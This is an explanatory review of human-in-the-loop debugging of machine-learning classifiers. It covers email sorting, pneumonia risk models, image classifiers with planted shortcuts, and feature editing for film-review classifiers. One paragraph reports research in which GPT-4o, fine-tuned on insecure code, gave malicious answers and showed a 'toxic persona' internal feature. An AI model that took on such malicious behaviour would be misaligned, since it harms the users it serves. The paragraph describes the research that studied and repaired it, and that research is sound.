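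The classifier is a multinomial naive Bayes model. It is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others once the folder is known. The probability that message d belongs in folder c is proportional to

Pr(c) × Π Pr(w | c)^f(w)

where Pr(c) is the folder's share of the training messages, f(w) is the number of times word w occurs in the message, and Π means multiplying over all the words. The probability of a word in a folder is

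Pr(w | c) = (p(w, c) + F(w, c)) / Σ (p(x, c) + F(x, c))

F(w, c) counts how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and the sum runs over all the features x. The term p, normally 1, stops a word that has never occurred in a folder from making the whole product zero. EluciDebug also uses p to apply users' corrections. When a user drags a word's bar up, it raises p, as if the word had occurred more often in that folder.

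Here is how that works with some made-up counts. The hockey and baseball folders hold five training messages each, so folder size favours neither.

| Occurrences in training messages | ice | bat | season | puck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hockey | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

At first the classifier uses only "ice", "bat" and "season". The probability of "season" is (1 + 2)/(3 + 7) = 0.3 in hockey and (1 + 3)/(3 + 7) = 0.4 in baseball. A new message contains "season" and "puck" once each. Since "puck" is not yet a feature, the message has a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 43% chance of being about hockey, and the classifier puts it in baseball. The user then makes three changes, one after another:

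| Change | Probability of hockey |
| --- | --- |
| None yet | 43% |
| Add "puck" as a feature | 56% |
| Drag its hockey bar up, so that p goes from 1 to 5 | 68% |
| Remove "season" | 76% |

Adding the word is enough to move the message. Dragging the bar makes the classifier more confident, but it also lowers the hockey probability of "season" from 0.25 to 0.19, although the user never touched it, because the probabilities within a folder must add up to 1. This is one reason people find it hard to foresee what a change will do, even in a very small model.

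EluciDebug shows the same quantities in two places. A word cloud beside each message shows the words that affected its classification. A word is larger the more its probability differs between the folders, and it has the colour of the folder where it is more probable. A separate chart has a pair of bars for every feature, and users make their changes there.

### EluciDebug against labelling alone

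Kulesza and colleagues asked 77 people, none of whom had taken more than an introductory programming course, to sort newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each sport, and people could label another 1,185. For 30 minutes, 40 people used EluciDebug and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

| Average per person | Labels only | EluciDebug |
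| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | none | 34.5 |
| Words removed | none | 8.2 |
| Words reweighted | none | 18.3 |
| F1 of the classifier, using its selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 using all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score for understanding the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

EluciDebug's users ended with a better classifier than people who could only label messages, while labelling about a quarter as many. Each of their actions raised F1 by 0.34% on average, against 0.16% for the label-only group. EluciDebug's users also removed 7.4 of the 10 starting words the algorithm had chosen.

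But in that comparison the labels-only classifier could use just 10 words, which the program chose again after every label. The researchers then ran a second analysis that ignored users' changes to the words and let both classifiers use every word in the labelled messages. The labels-only classifier scored 0.94 and EluciDebug's scored 0.87. The 47 labels from EluciDebug's users had given 0.85 when combined with their hand-picked words, so a developer could have discarded all their changes to the words without losing any accuracy.

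Their explanations may still have helped them choose which messages to label. After the same number of actions, the labels-only group never did better than the EluciDebug group, even with the full vocabulary. This supports the approach for someone like Alice, who can't label 182 messages because Bob hasn't written them, but it suggests that labeling alone is better for a company with thousands of messages and people to label them.

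EluciDebug's users scored 5.4 points higher on understanding, but the test favoured them. Both groups read a few training messages about swimming and tennis, then explained how a classifier would sort 12 more, but only EluciDebug's users had a chart of the important words. Four points of their lead came from "subtle" words, which have no obvious link to a sport but are easy to spot on a chart. The result shows that people can read the chart, but not that they had formed a better idea of classifiers in general. Both groups did badly on the effect of folder size, with 1.8 and 0.6 points out of 8. People who scored higher tended to have better classifiers (a correlation of 0.28), but this figure pools the two groups, so some of it may reflect EluciDebug's users doing better on both.

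All the messages came from newsgroups, so the experiment also can't show whether people removed words that would have been unreliable outside newsgroups. The word-deletion experiment with crowd workers used web pages about religion to test this.

### Separating explanations from corrections

EluciDebug's users had both explanations and a way to correct words, and the comparison group had neither. In 2020, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested the two separately in *No Explainability without Accountability*. They asked 180 crowd workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, to try out a classifier that would sort their boss's email into hockey and baseball. The researchers trained it on 16 messages, and it was right 76.5% of the time.

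Each worker reviewed 20 predictions, 5 of them wrong. Half the workers saw explanations highlighting the three words that most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words that should matter and the sport those words indicated. The classifier did not change during the session, so differences in the workers' opinions of it could not come from real improvement. Afterwards, the workers said whether using the classifier would frustrate them.

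| Agreed that they would feel frustrated | No feedback | Labels | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that a system with a weak model should not show explanations without also accepting corrections. This is good advice for keeping users happy, but if the aim is to find bad models, frustration may be the right reaction to a classifier that misfiles a quarter of the emails. The explanations may also have made the classifier look worse than it was, because the highlighted words could be evidence for the sport it had not chosen.

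In a second experiment, the classifier was right 94.4% of the time, and neither explanations nor feedback clearly affected frustration. Most people who saw explanations said that the model was good enough. This suggests that explanations make people's opinions of a model match its quality more closely.

People also expected too much. Naming words led them to expect more improvement than giving no feedback did, which is reasonable, but explanations did not change their expectations. In the first experiment, 47% of those who gave no feedback still thought the model would do better on new messages, and 53% predicted that it would now correctly file an email they were shown that it had already misfiled. One participant in the second experiment said that the machine learns from each experience as it "gains consciousness". Users who believe this may wait for a program to improve on its own instead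 of correcting it.

After the sessions, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback to the weak classifier. Labels raised its accuracy to an average of 83.6%, and words raised it to 86.2%. Seeing explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the improvement came from what people knew about hockey and baseball, not from the explanations. The word-deletion experiment did not compare people who had seen explanations with people who had not.

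The result doesn't fully apply to objecting to words the classifier already uses, because these workers were adding words. Anyone can suggest "puck" without knowing which words the classifier uses, but to object to "Posting", a person has to know that the classifier relies on it, and an explanation is an obvious way to find out. Highlighted words made up 28% of the choices of people who saw explanations and 21% of the choices of those who didn't, so explanations changed what people wrote, though they didn't make it more useful.

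With the better classifier there was much less to gain. Labels raised its accuracy to 95.1% and words to 95.8%.

### Setting weights, noticing faults and losing trust

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe two findings that count against asking users for this kind of help. In a study outside language processing, Ghai and colleagues (2021) observed that people, especially lay people, are poor at correcting explanations with numbers, for instance by setting weights. They also found that people focus on the few features that differ most from what they expected and overlook the rest.

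A system can easily avoid the trouble with numbers by not asking users for them. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments, people chose only a word and a sport, and the researchers raised the word's weight by 20% for that sport and lowered it by 20% for the other. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that 20% may not be the best figure, but a developer could choose one using a development set. EluciDebug asked people to set weights, and its users made 18.3 such changes on average, compared with 42.7 additions and removals of features. The EluciDebug paper doesn't report how much each kind of change contributed, so the reweighting may have added little.

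Selective attention is a more serious problem. People can consider every word when there are 10 on the screen, but with 16,000 they will react to whatever looks odd. This helps them find a faulty word like "Posting", which looks odd among words about religion, but not one that seems to belong there.

Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) reported that giving feedback made people trust a system less and think it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. Smith-Renner and colleagues found mixed results. Feedback increased trust in their weak classifier, but people who named words for that classifier also rated it as less accurate than people who gave no feedback. With the strong classifier, people who named words without seeing explanations trusted it less than people who had neither. Perhaps people look harder for mistakes when they have to supply corrections. This does no harm when the model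 is poor, but it is a problem when users continue to distrust a model that has improved, which is a good reason to show them what each correction changed.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that it is safer to collect feedback from developers or subject experts than from end users, though they accept that some faults need feedback from users. Alice's folders are such a case, since no expert knows what she wants in them. Yet none of these experiments drew on the private knowledge that makes Alice the best person to correct her own program. Participants worked on a stranger's messages, on transcripts with someone else's codes, or on hockey and baseball, where the right answer is the same for everyone.

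## The case for explanations as an inspection tool for practitioners

A user like Alice can give her email program feedback when it makes a mistake, but only a practitioner can inspect its training data or retrain it in a different way. Some researchers therefore see explanations mainly as an inspection tool that suggests possible faults in a model for the practitioner to check. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, borrow a four-step description of this work from software debugging. The practitioner forms a hypothesis about the fault, sets up a way to check it, runs the check and makes a correction. It is wise to inspect the model again afterwards, because retraining may not have had the intended effect.

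### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities. But Caruana, Lou and colleagues recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

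The warning came from a different model, made of rules people could read. Under one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, the opposite of what doctors would expect. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed would send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

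The simpler model had learned the asthma pattern, so the researchers assumed that the neural networks had too. Nobody found it by looking inside the networks. The researchers knew several ways to fix it, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

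Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained a generalized additive model, which computes

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk, so a doctor can read the model as a series of graphs. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. Their final version also had 10 terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. On this dataset, they got a readable model without giving up accuracy.

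The asthma graph again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues say this can be repaired by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. The model turns a score into a probability of death with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose an asthmatic patient has a score of −2.2, of which the asthma term contributes −0.3.

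| Repair | Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.3 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Delete the term | 0 | −1.9 | 13% |
| Redraw the graph | +0.5 | −1.4 | 20% |

Deleting the term stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but the model still doesn't account for the real danger of asthma. Redrawing the graph can correct that, but someone with medical knowledge has to choose the value. The data can't show whether +0.5 is right, because so many of the asthmatics received intensive care.

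The graphs also showed patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating the patterns before editing the model. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the old neural networks had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based model had no rules about either. The researchers had been right to worry about faults they couldn't see, since reading one simple model wasn't enough to find them all.

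Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. According to Caruana's *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to asthmatics under their usual care, while a hospital deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it. The graph is the same in both cases, so a practitioner has to know the intended use before deciding what to change.

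Caruana and colleagues report no results for an edited model. The usual test set would help little, because its patients had received the same kind of care. A proper test would need asthmatic patients who had not received intensive treatment, and withholding treatment to get them would be unethical. The case is therefore good evidence that inspection can find a dangerous pattern, but it doesn't show how well the repair works.

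### The source tag on the horse pictures

Practitioners can often test a suspicion about images by editing them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They examined a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs, using heatmaps that highlight the parts of a picture that count towards a prediction. For some pictures of horses, the heatmap highlighted a small line of text in the corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this kind of text.

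The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car as a horse. These tests are stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, because they show that the tag changes the prediction. The students who mentioned snow after seeing explanations of the wolf and husky classifier could not run such a test.

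Finding a tag like this by looking through heatmaps one at a time takes patience and some luck. Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to group similar heatmaps automatically, so a person could look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. Editing the pictures confirmed the diagnosis but did not change the classifier. To repair it, a practitioner could crop out the tags, retrain, and repeat the test with the car.

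### One full cycle with DeepFuse

Practitioners don't always know what to do about a bad heatmap. For *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Sun, Gao and colleagues interviewed five people who built image classifiers professionally. One said that his team had seen totally unreasonable heatmaps for the model's mistakes but had not solved many of the failures. He wanted a drawing tool that would let him show the model which parts of a picture it had missed. Another said that nobody could tell whether a few bad heatmaps were a real pattern or noise.

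Sun and colleagues built a tool of this kind, called DeepFuse, and tested it with 12 people, six from universities and six from industry. All but one rated themselves as intermediate or experienced at building image classifiers. Their task was to improve a classifier that labelled photographs of people as male or female.

The researchers had planted a fault by putting a green star in the corner of a third of the training pictures of men and none of the pictures of women. The resulting classifier was 74% accurate on pictures without stars. They prepared 500 pictures for inspection and 500 for the final test, with a star on every picture of a woman and none on the pictures of men. On the inspection pictures, accuracy fell to 43.8%, and the classifier mislabelled 77.6% of the women.

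Each participant went through one cycle over two days:

1. Inspect the model. DeepFuse made a heatmap for each picture and grouped the pictures by the objects in the highlighted area. An object detector that knows 80 kinds of object, such as people and bicycles, identified them.
2. Diagnose the fault. The participant said which objects were relevant to the task. DeepFuse then suggested which heatmaps were reasonable, and the participant corrected its suggestions.
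3. Change the model. For each unreasonable heatmap, the participant accepted a suggested outline of the relevant area or drew a new one. The researchers then retrained the model to reduce two kinds of error together, wrong labels and heatmaps that didn't match the outlines.
4. Look again. The next day, the participant compared the old and new models on the test pictures.

Participants spent an average of 25 minutes using DeepFuse on the first day and 20 on the second. All 12 ended with a more accurate model. Sun and colleagues compared these models with the original and with one they had retrained without corrections.

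| Result on the test pictures | Original | Retrained without corrections | Retrained with corrections (average of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 47.6% | 79.0% | 82.95% |
| Heatmaps rated reasonable | 51.8% | 79.4% | 89.55% |
| Overlap between heatmap and person, from 0 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Accuracy rose by about 35 percentage points, but ordinary retraining accounted for 31 of them and the corrections added only about four. Participants may have contributed little to those four points, because the software suggested the outlines. A version of DeepFuse that accepted all its own suggestions might have done just as well, but the study didn't test one. Participants also didn't have to test their diagnosis, for instance by erasing the star from a few pictures to see whether the labels changed.

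The test pictures also make the improvement hard to interpret. Every woman in them had a star and no man did, so a model that had learned to associate the star with women would have scored very well without using the person's appearance. Nearly 90% of the corrected models' heatmaps looked reasonable, which suggests the models weren't doing this. But the retraining had rewarded heatmaps that matched the outlines, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Pictures without stars, on which the original model had scored 74%, would have made a better final test.

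The participants rated DeepFuse's ability to improve the model at 6.08 out of 7 on average. But two thought it less effective than their usual methods, and six pointed out that people may disagree about which part of an image a model should rely on. The right area is fairly obvious in a photograph of one person but would be less so in a chest X-ray, for which Sun and colleagues say users would need clearer guidelines.

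Researchers have also carried out a cycle of this kind on a language model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied versions of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They compared patterns inside the model before and after this training and found one, which they called a toxic persona, that strongly influenced the behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This repair didn't require finding the toxic persona, since anyone who noticed the malicious answers could have tried the same extra training. As with the green star, the researchers had also created the fault themselves and knew which training data had caused it.

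### How practitioners search for bugs

DeepFuse led its users through fixed steps. Balayn and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, wanted to see what practitioners would do if they could choose their own steps. They held 18 one-hour sessions with people who had machine-learning experience, though six had built at most one image model. Each participant took over a classifier for 10 bird species, supposedly from an intern who had left the company, and had to decide whether it was ready for release.

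The researchers had chosen the training pictures to create several bugs. Every gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did, so the model used the cactus to recognise the species. The model had also learned that pine grosbeaks are red, which is true of the males but not of the yellow females. Some of these bugs caused visible mistakes, but in other cases the model was right for a bad reason, as when it recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them.

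Participants, none of whom had expert knowledge of birds, could see heatmaps for single pictures and lists of the features the model used most for each species. They could also search for pictures containing a particular feature, look up how an expert would identify each bird, and consult a table of which species the model confused. The researchers put these tools in separate tabs and told participants they could use them in any order.

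Two-thirds of the participants in Balayn and colleagues' study successfully identified bugs. The researchers gave one point for finding a bug and proposing a suitable correction, and half a point for describing a bug well without a suitable correction. The average score was 3.5, and some experienced participants found as many as seven bugs. The scores partly reflect help from the researchers, who first let people explore freely and later discussed four particular failures with them.

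The successful participants often used one kind of explanation to check another. Some started with a heatmap, suspected a feature and then looked for it in the overall list. Others began with the list and checked a few pictures. It took both to explain why the model had labelled one American goldfinch as a pine grosbeak. The list showed that the model generally relied on red to identify grosbeaks, and the picture showed that the lighting had given this goldfinch a reddish colour.

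The participants often proposed specific repairs. Five suggested adding classes, such as separate ones for male and female pine grosbeaks. Three blamed how the images had been prepared, saying that low resolution or too much background hid the differences between similar birds. They couldn't have expressed either idea by only listing features to delete. But nobody tried any of these repairs, so we don't know whether they would have worked.

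Some participants with little experience of image models didn't know where to start, but hearing how others had used the tools was enough to help them. Three very experienced participants found fewer than two bugs each because their usual methods didn't involve looking at a model's features. The researchers left these three out of their plots, which makes the experienced group look better than it was. Participants rarely thought to look for bugs behind correct predictions unless the researchers prompted them or they came across one by chance.

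Some participants also reported bugs that didn't exist. They blamed a feature after looking at very few pictures, or assumed that whatever the model used in its correct predictions must be a good feature. One participant concluded early on that the model relied too much on colour and then looked only for examples that agreed. The tools did make it easier to test hypotheses, which most practitioners in the researchers' earlier interviews had not done. But the study had no comparison group working on the same bugs with fewer explanations, so it doesn't show how many bugs the participants would have found anyway.

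### Data scientists who trusted the charts too much

The main objection to relying on practitioners is that they, too, misread explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met at work. They then built these problems into an exercise with 1994 census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company explored the data and the model, each using one of two tools.

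Six participants used a generalized additive model, a readable kind of model that Caruana and colleagues had applied to pneumonia. The other five used SHAP, which explains a more complex model by dividing the credit for each prediction among the features. Participants answered questions about each problem, and Kaur and colleagues gave them credit for showing any confusion or suspicion, or for saying something needed more testing.

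| Problem in the exercise | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
| --- | --- |
| The age of some high earners replaced by the average, 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 |
| Data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 |
| Only 20 mistakes to learn from when improving the model | 8 |

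The last two rows make the participants look better than they should, because an experienced data scientist could spot those problems without reading a chart. The first four rows concern defects in the data, and participants noticed only 11 of a possible 44 (25%). They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw that being 38 had a strong positive effect on predicted income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

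Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds thought the model was ready to deploy. One participant, who had seen the correct charts, approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they might have inherited assets.

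Such stories are easy to tell about a chart of income. The researchers in the pneumonia project had a firm reason to reject the rule because they knew that asthma was dangerous, but few people have a firm belief about whether 38-year-olds earn more than 37-year-olds. Even so, some people in the survey were suspicious, and one asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" An inspection tool should prompt questions like this one, which a practitioner with access to the data could have answered by counting how many people were exactly 38.

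The survey showed participants the results of tests that other people had run and didn't let them explore the data themselves, so it is a better measure of how people read charts than of how well they debug. The smaller study did let participants explore the data, which makes its results harder to dismiss. But neither study had a group that worked without the tools, so we can't tell whether the charts made people more careless or failed to make them more careful.

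Caruana co-wrote both the pneumonia paper and this one. Kaur and colleagues argue that developers should test their tools on the people who will use them, not that practitioners should stop inspecting models. People in the survey read the charts more accurately with the additive model than with SHAP and found the work less demanding. The more experienced data scientists were also less inclined to approve the model after seeing scrambled charts.

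Balayn and colleagues' results suggest that some of the misreading is easy to correct. When they warned participants not to assume that the features behind correct predictions were good ones, the participants reconsidered which bugs might be present. A developer could build that warning into the tool.

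## The case that choosing features one at a time does not improve a model

People who delete a suspicious feature usually check whether the model's score goes up. Wu and colleagues argue that this check becomes misleading when people repeat it for one feature after another. In their main experiment, people with machine-learning training chose which words a classifier of film reviews could use, and its F1 score rose as they worked. But the researchers found no improvement when they tested the finished classifiers on other reviews.

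### Choices that look right one at a time

Wu and colleagues call a decision local when the person making it doesn't have, or doesn't consider, all the available information. Suppose a classifier labels a negative review as positive because a sarcastic reviewer called the closing credits the best part of the film. Deleting the feature "best" corrects that prediction, but it may spoil the predictions for many sincere reviews that the person hasn't looked at. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have found that individually compelling choices can add up to a poor overall result.

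Local decisions can go wrong when people are over-confident in their own sense of a word, or when they rely too much on the score and so adapt the classifier to the particular examples used to calculate it. Wu and colleagues suspect that most tools for choosing features encourage local decisions, because users change one thing and then react to how the latest version of the model responds. They include EluciDebug, the email sorter with adjustable words, among these tools.

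### What people go by when they judge a word

The first experiment tested whether people rely more on a word's meaning or on the score. Wu and colleagues asked each of 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of 56 words were relevant to a classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive or negative. For each word, the workers saw ten short extracts from reviews that contained it, and the classifier's scores with and without the word.

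The researchers had no classifier and invented the scores. The workers thought the scores came from a real classifier and knew only that they might be wrong. Inventing the scores let the researchers pair every kind of word with every kind of score. For example, "amazing" got a score of 52 if the classifier supposedly used it and 94 if it didn't, while "life" got 96 and 58.

To measure how strongly positive or negative each word was, Wu and colleagues used a dictionary called SentiWordNet. They then fitted a formula to the workers' answers:

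logit = −1.301 + 1.061ΔS + 3.464|P| − 0.621ΔS|P|

ΔS is the score with the word minus the score without it. |P| is the strength of the word's sentiment, whether positive or negative. The chance that a worker calls the word relevant is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)).

For a word with strong sentiment and no difference between its scores, |P| is 1 and ΔS is 0. The logit is −1.301 + 3.464 = 2.163, which gives a 90% chance of "relevant". For a neutral word with a score strongly in its favour, |P| is 0 and ΔS is 1. The logit is −1.301 + 1.061 = −0.240, which gives a 44% chance. Wu and colleagues put both inputs on a common scale but don't say how, so these cases show how the two influences compare and are not predictions for particular words.

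The last term of the formula makes the score matter less when the word's meaning is already clear. Raising ΔS from 0 to 1 increases the chance of a "relevant" answer from 21% to 44% for a neutral word, but only from 90% to 93% for a strongly positive or negative one. Workers also took longer when a word's meaning conflicted with its score, which suggests that they noticed.

The scores were invented, so these results don't show that the workers were over-confident. A worker who insisted that "amazing" was relevant was relying on sound knowledge rather than a made-up number. The researchers needed a real classifier to find out whether such choices help.

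### Practitioners edit a real classifier

For the second experiment, Wu and colleagues recruited 25 students and researchers who had taken a machine-learning course or had experience building models. Each participant got a random forest trained on 400 film reviews. Its roughly 6,460 features were single words and phrases of two or three words.

The participants judged, one at a time, the 56 features that best predicted the label in the training data. For each feature, the program trained one forest with it and one without it, and showed the F1 of both on a development set of 100 reviews. If the participant chose "not relevant", the program deleted the feature and continued with the changed classifier. The researchers kept another 2,500 reviews as a test set.

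| Average F1 | Before editing | After editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development set (100 reviews) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set (2,500 reviews) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

On the test set, F1 fell by 0.011 on average, which a statistical test could not distinguish from no change (p = 0.230). A participant who saw only the development score would have thought the edits had improved the model. The printed figures don't quite fit together, because the paper gives the standard deviation of the change as 0.019, and with 25 people a fall of 0.011 would normally be statistically significant. Either way, the edits did not improve the test score, but it is less certain whether they made the model worse.

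Some participants ended with a better classifier. Wu and colleagues looked for something that set these participants apart, such as the order of the words, particular choices or the number of words kept, but found nothing. Even in the successful sessions they plot, test F1 rose and fell from one word to the next. They conclude that the differences between participants were probably due to chance.

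The study had no comparison group in which a computer deleted words at random. Participants deleted an average of 28.3 of the 56 words, which is a lot given that these were the most informative words in the training data. If random deletions had lowered F1 by much more than 0.011, the participants' knowledge would have been useful.

### How a development set wears out

When a model's development score rises but its test score stays flat, the usual explanation is overfitting, which means the model has adapted to chance patterns in the data used to build it. Developers normally worry about overfitting to the training data, but people's choices can also cause overfitting.

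Suppose a classifier gets 77 of 100 development reviews right, and a person considers deleting ten words that don't affect its accuracy in general. Each deletion will still change a few predictions. Say that five of the deletions happen to raise the number of development reviews it gets right by two each, and the other five lower it by two each. If the person makes only the five helpful deletions, the classifier could get 87 development reviews right but would still get 77% of new reviews right. This error can occur even when each choice is careful, because the person uses the same 100 reviews to make every choice and to judge the result. The test set doesn't have this problem because nobody used it to choose anything.

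*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about validation data, another name for a development set. If people can change a model in response to its validation results, the validation set is in effect more training data.

The development set in the film-review experiment was small enough for sampling noise to matter. When a classifier is right about 77% of the time, its accuracy on 100 random reviews will typically be off by about four percentage points. A single word appeared to change F1 by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, so the change participants typically saw on the screen was about as large as the noise. It was also larger than the 0.040 they gained over the whole session.

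But the participants can't have relied much on the score. On average, the scores favoured deleting 25.8 of the 56 words, and 14.2 of a participant's 28.3 deletions agreed with them. Someone who deleted the same number without looking at the scores would have agreed about 13 times. Afterwards, participants rated the importance of the score at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their knowledge of the word. According to the formula that Wu and colleagues fitted to the participants' choices, they followed the score to some extent, perhaps mainly when the difference was large. Overfitting probably explains why the development score rose, but not why the participants' knowledge of words, which guided most of their choices, didn't raise the test score.

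### Simulated users with different data and algorithms

Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 editing sessions because one experiment with 25 people can't show whether the result depends on film reviews, random forests or the amount of data. They combined three ways of judging a feature, three editing strategies, three datasets, three amounts of data, three learning algorithms and four levels of regularisation, and ran each combination 100 times. Regularisation penalises or limits a model to keep it from fitting its training data too closely.

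One simulated user accepted a change only if it raised the development score, and another judged changes only by how strongly positive or negative the words were. A third weighed both criteria as the practitioners had. A simulated user either deleted features, replaced single words with phrases containing them, or went through misclassified documents and changed features until the model classified each one correctly. Sessions ended only after 1,000 rejected changes in a row, so the simulated users were far more persistent than a person would be.

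Neither the three ways of judging features nor the three strategies had a clear effect on average test F1, though the other conditions did. The researchers had expected replacing words with phrases to work best, because "destroy the movie" is much clearer than "destroy", but it did no better than the others.

| Condition | Average effect of editing on test F1 |
| --- | --- |
| 500 examples | Gain |
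| 1,000 examples | No clear effect |
| 5,000 examples | Loss |
| Film reviews | Small gain |
| Tweets | Loss |
| Emails, sorted into spam and other | Loss |
| Logistic regression | Loss |
| Random forest or support vector machine | No clear effect |
| Strongest regularisation | Gain, but the model remained poor |

With 500 examples, many words appear only a few times and a learning algorithm can easily give them the wrong weight, so a rough rule about which words matter may be an improvement. With 5,000 examples, the data are a better guide to most words than the rule is. In a pilot, Wu and colleagues also tried 5, 50 and 100 examples. Editing helped on average with only 5, but the resulting classifiers did little better than guessing. Similarly, the strongest regularisation made the classifiers so crude that editing had plenty to improve, but even the edited ones were worse than ordinary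 unedited ones.

The development set was always a fifth of the examples, so it grew from 100 to 1,000. Larger development sets are harder to overfit, yet editing did more harm with them. This suggests that much of the loss came from deleting useful features rather than from fitting noise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a larger training set also contains more features, which gives a simulated user more changes to try.

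The changes in F1 were also small, with a standard deviation of about 0.019 for 500 examples and 0.009 for 5,000. Adding examples affected the final F1 much more than editing did, and Wu and colleagues conclude that people's time may be better spent on labelling. The EluciDebug experiment also favoured labelling when there were plenty of messages to label.

Some of the simulations are poor substitutes for real people. Two of the three simulated users relied at least partly on whether words were positive or negative, which helps classify film reviews but not spam. A person editing a spam filter would look for words like "prize" and "invoice", so the loss on emails is weak evidence about what people would do. Even for film reviews, the sentiment dictionary is limited, because it treats "Oscar" as neutral and can only score a phrase by averaging its words.

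The simulations also don't quite match the experiment. In the simulations, editing helped slightly with film reviews, and it helped with 500 examples, but the practitioners had 500 film reviews across their training and development sets and gained nothing. Perhaps real people are less consistent than the simulated ones, or 56 words were too few to make a difference.

### Who edited what

This is the strongest evidence against letting people choose features one at a time, but non-experts never edited a real classifier in any of it. The crowd workers judged words against invented scores, and the people who changed a classifier had training in machine learning. The link between the two groups is that they seemed to decide in similar ways. Wu and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the practitioners' choices:

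logit = −1.667 + 1.099ΔS + 3.270|P| − 0.054ΔS|P|

| Word and score | Crowd workers call it relevant | Practitioners call it relevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral word, equal scores | 21% | 16% |
| Neutral word, score in favour | 44% | 36% |
| Strong word, equal scores | 90% | 83% |
| Strong word, score in favour | 93% | 93% |
| Strong word, score against | 85% | 64% |

The percentages follow from the two formulas, with ΔS and |P| set to 0, 1 or −1. The groups are close except in the last row, where the practitioners are more willing to give up a strong word when the score counts against it. Even this comparison is shaky, because the invented scores differed by up to 50 points out of 100 and the real ones usually by a few, so one unit of ΔS probably represents different amounts in the two columns. The practitioners were also more consistent with one another than the crowd workers. It is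 reasonable to guess that crowd workers would have done no better with the real classifier, but nobody has tested this.

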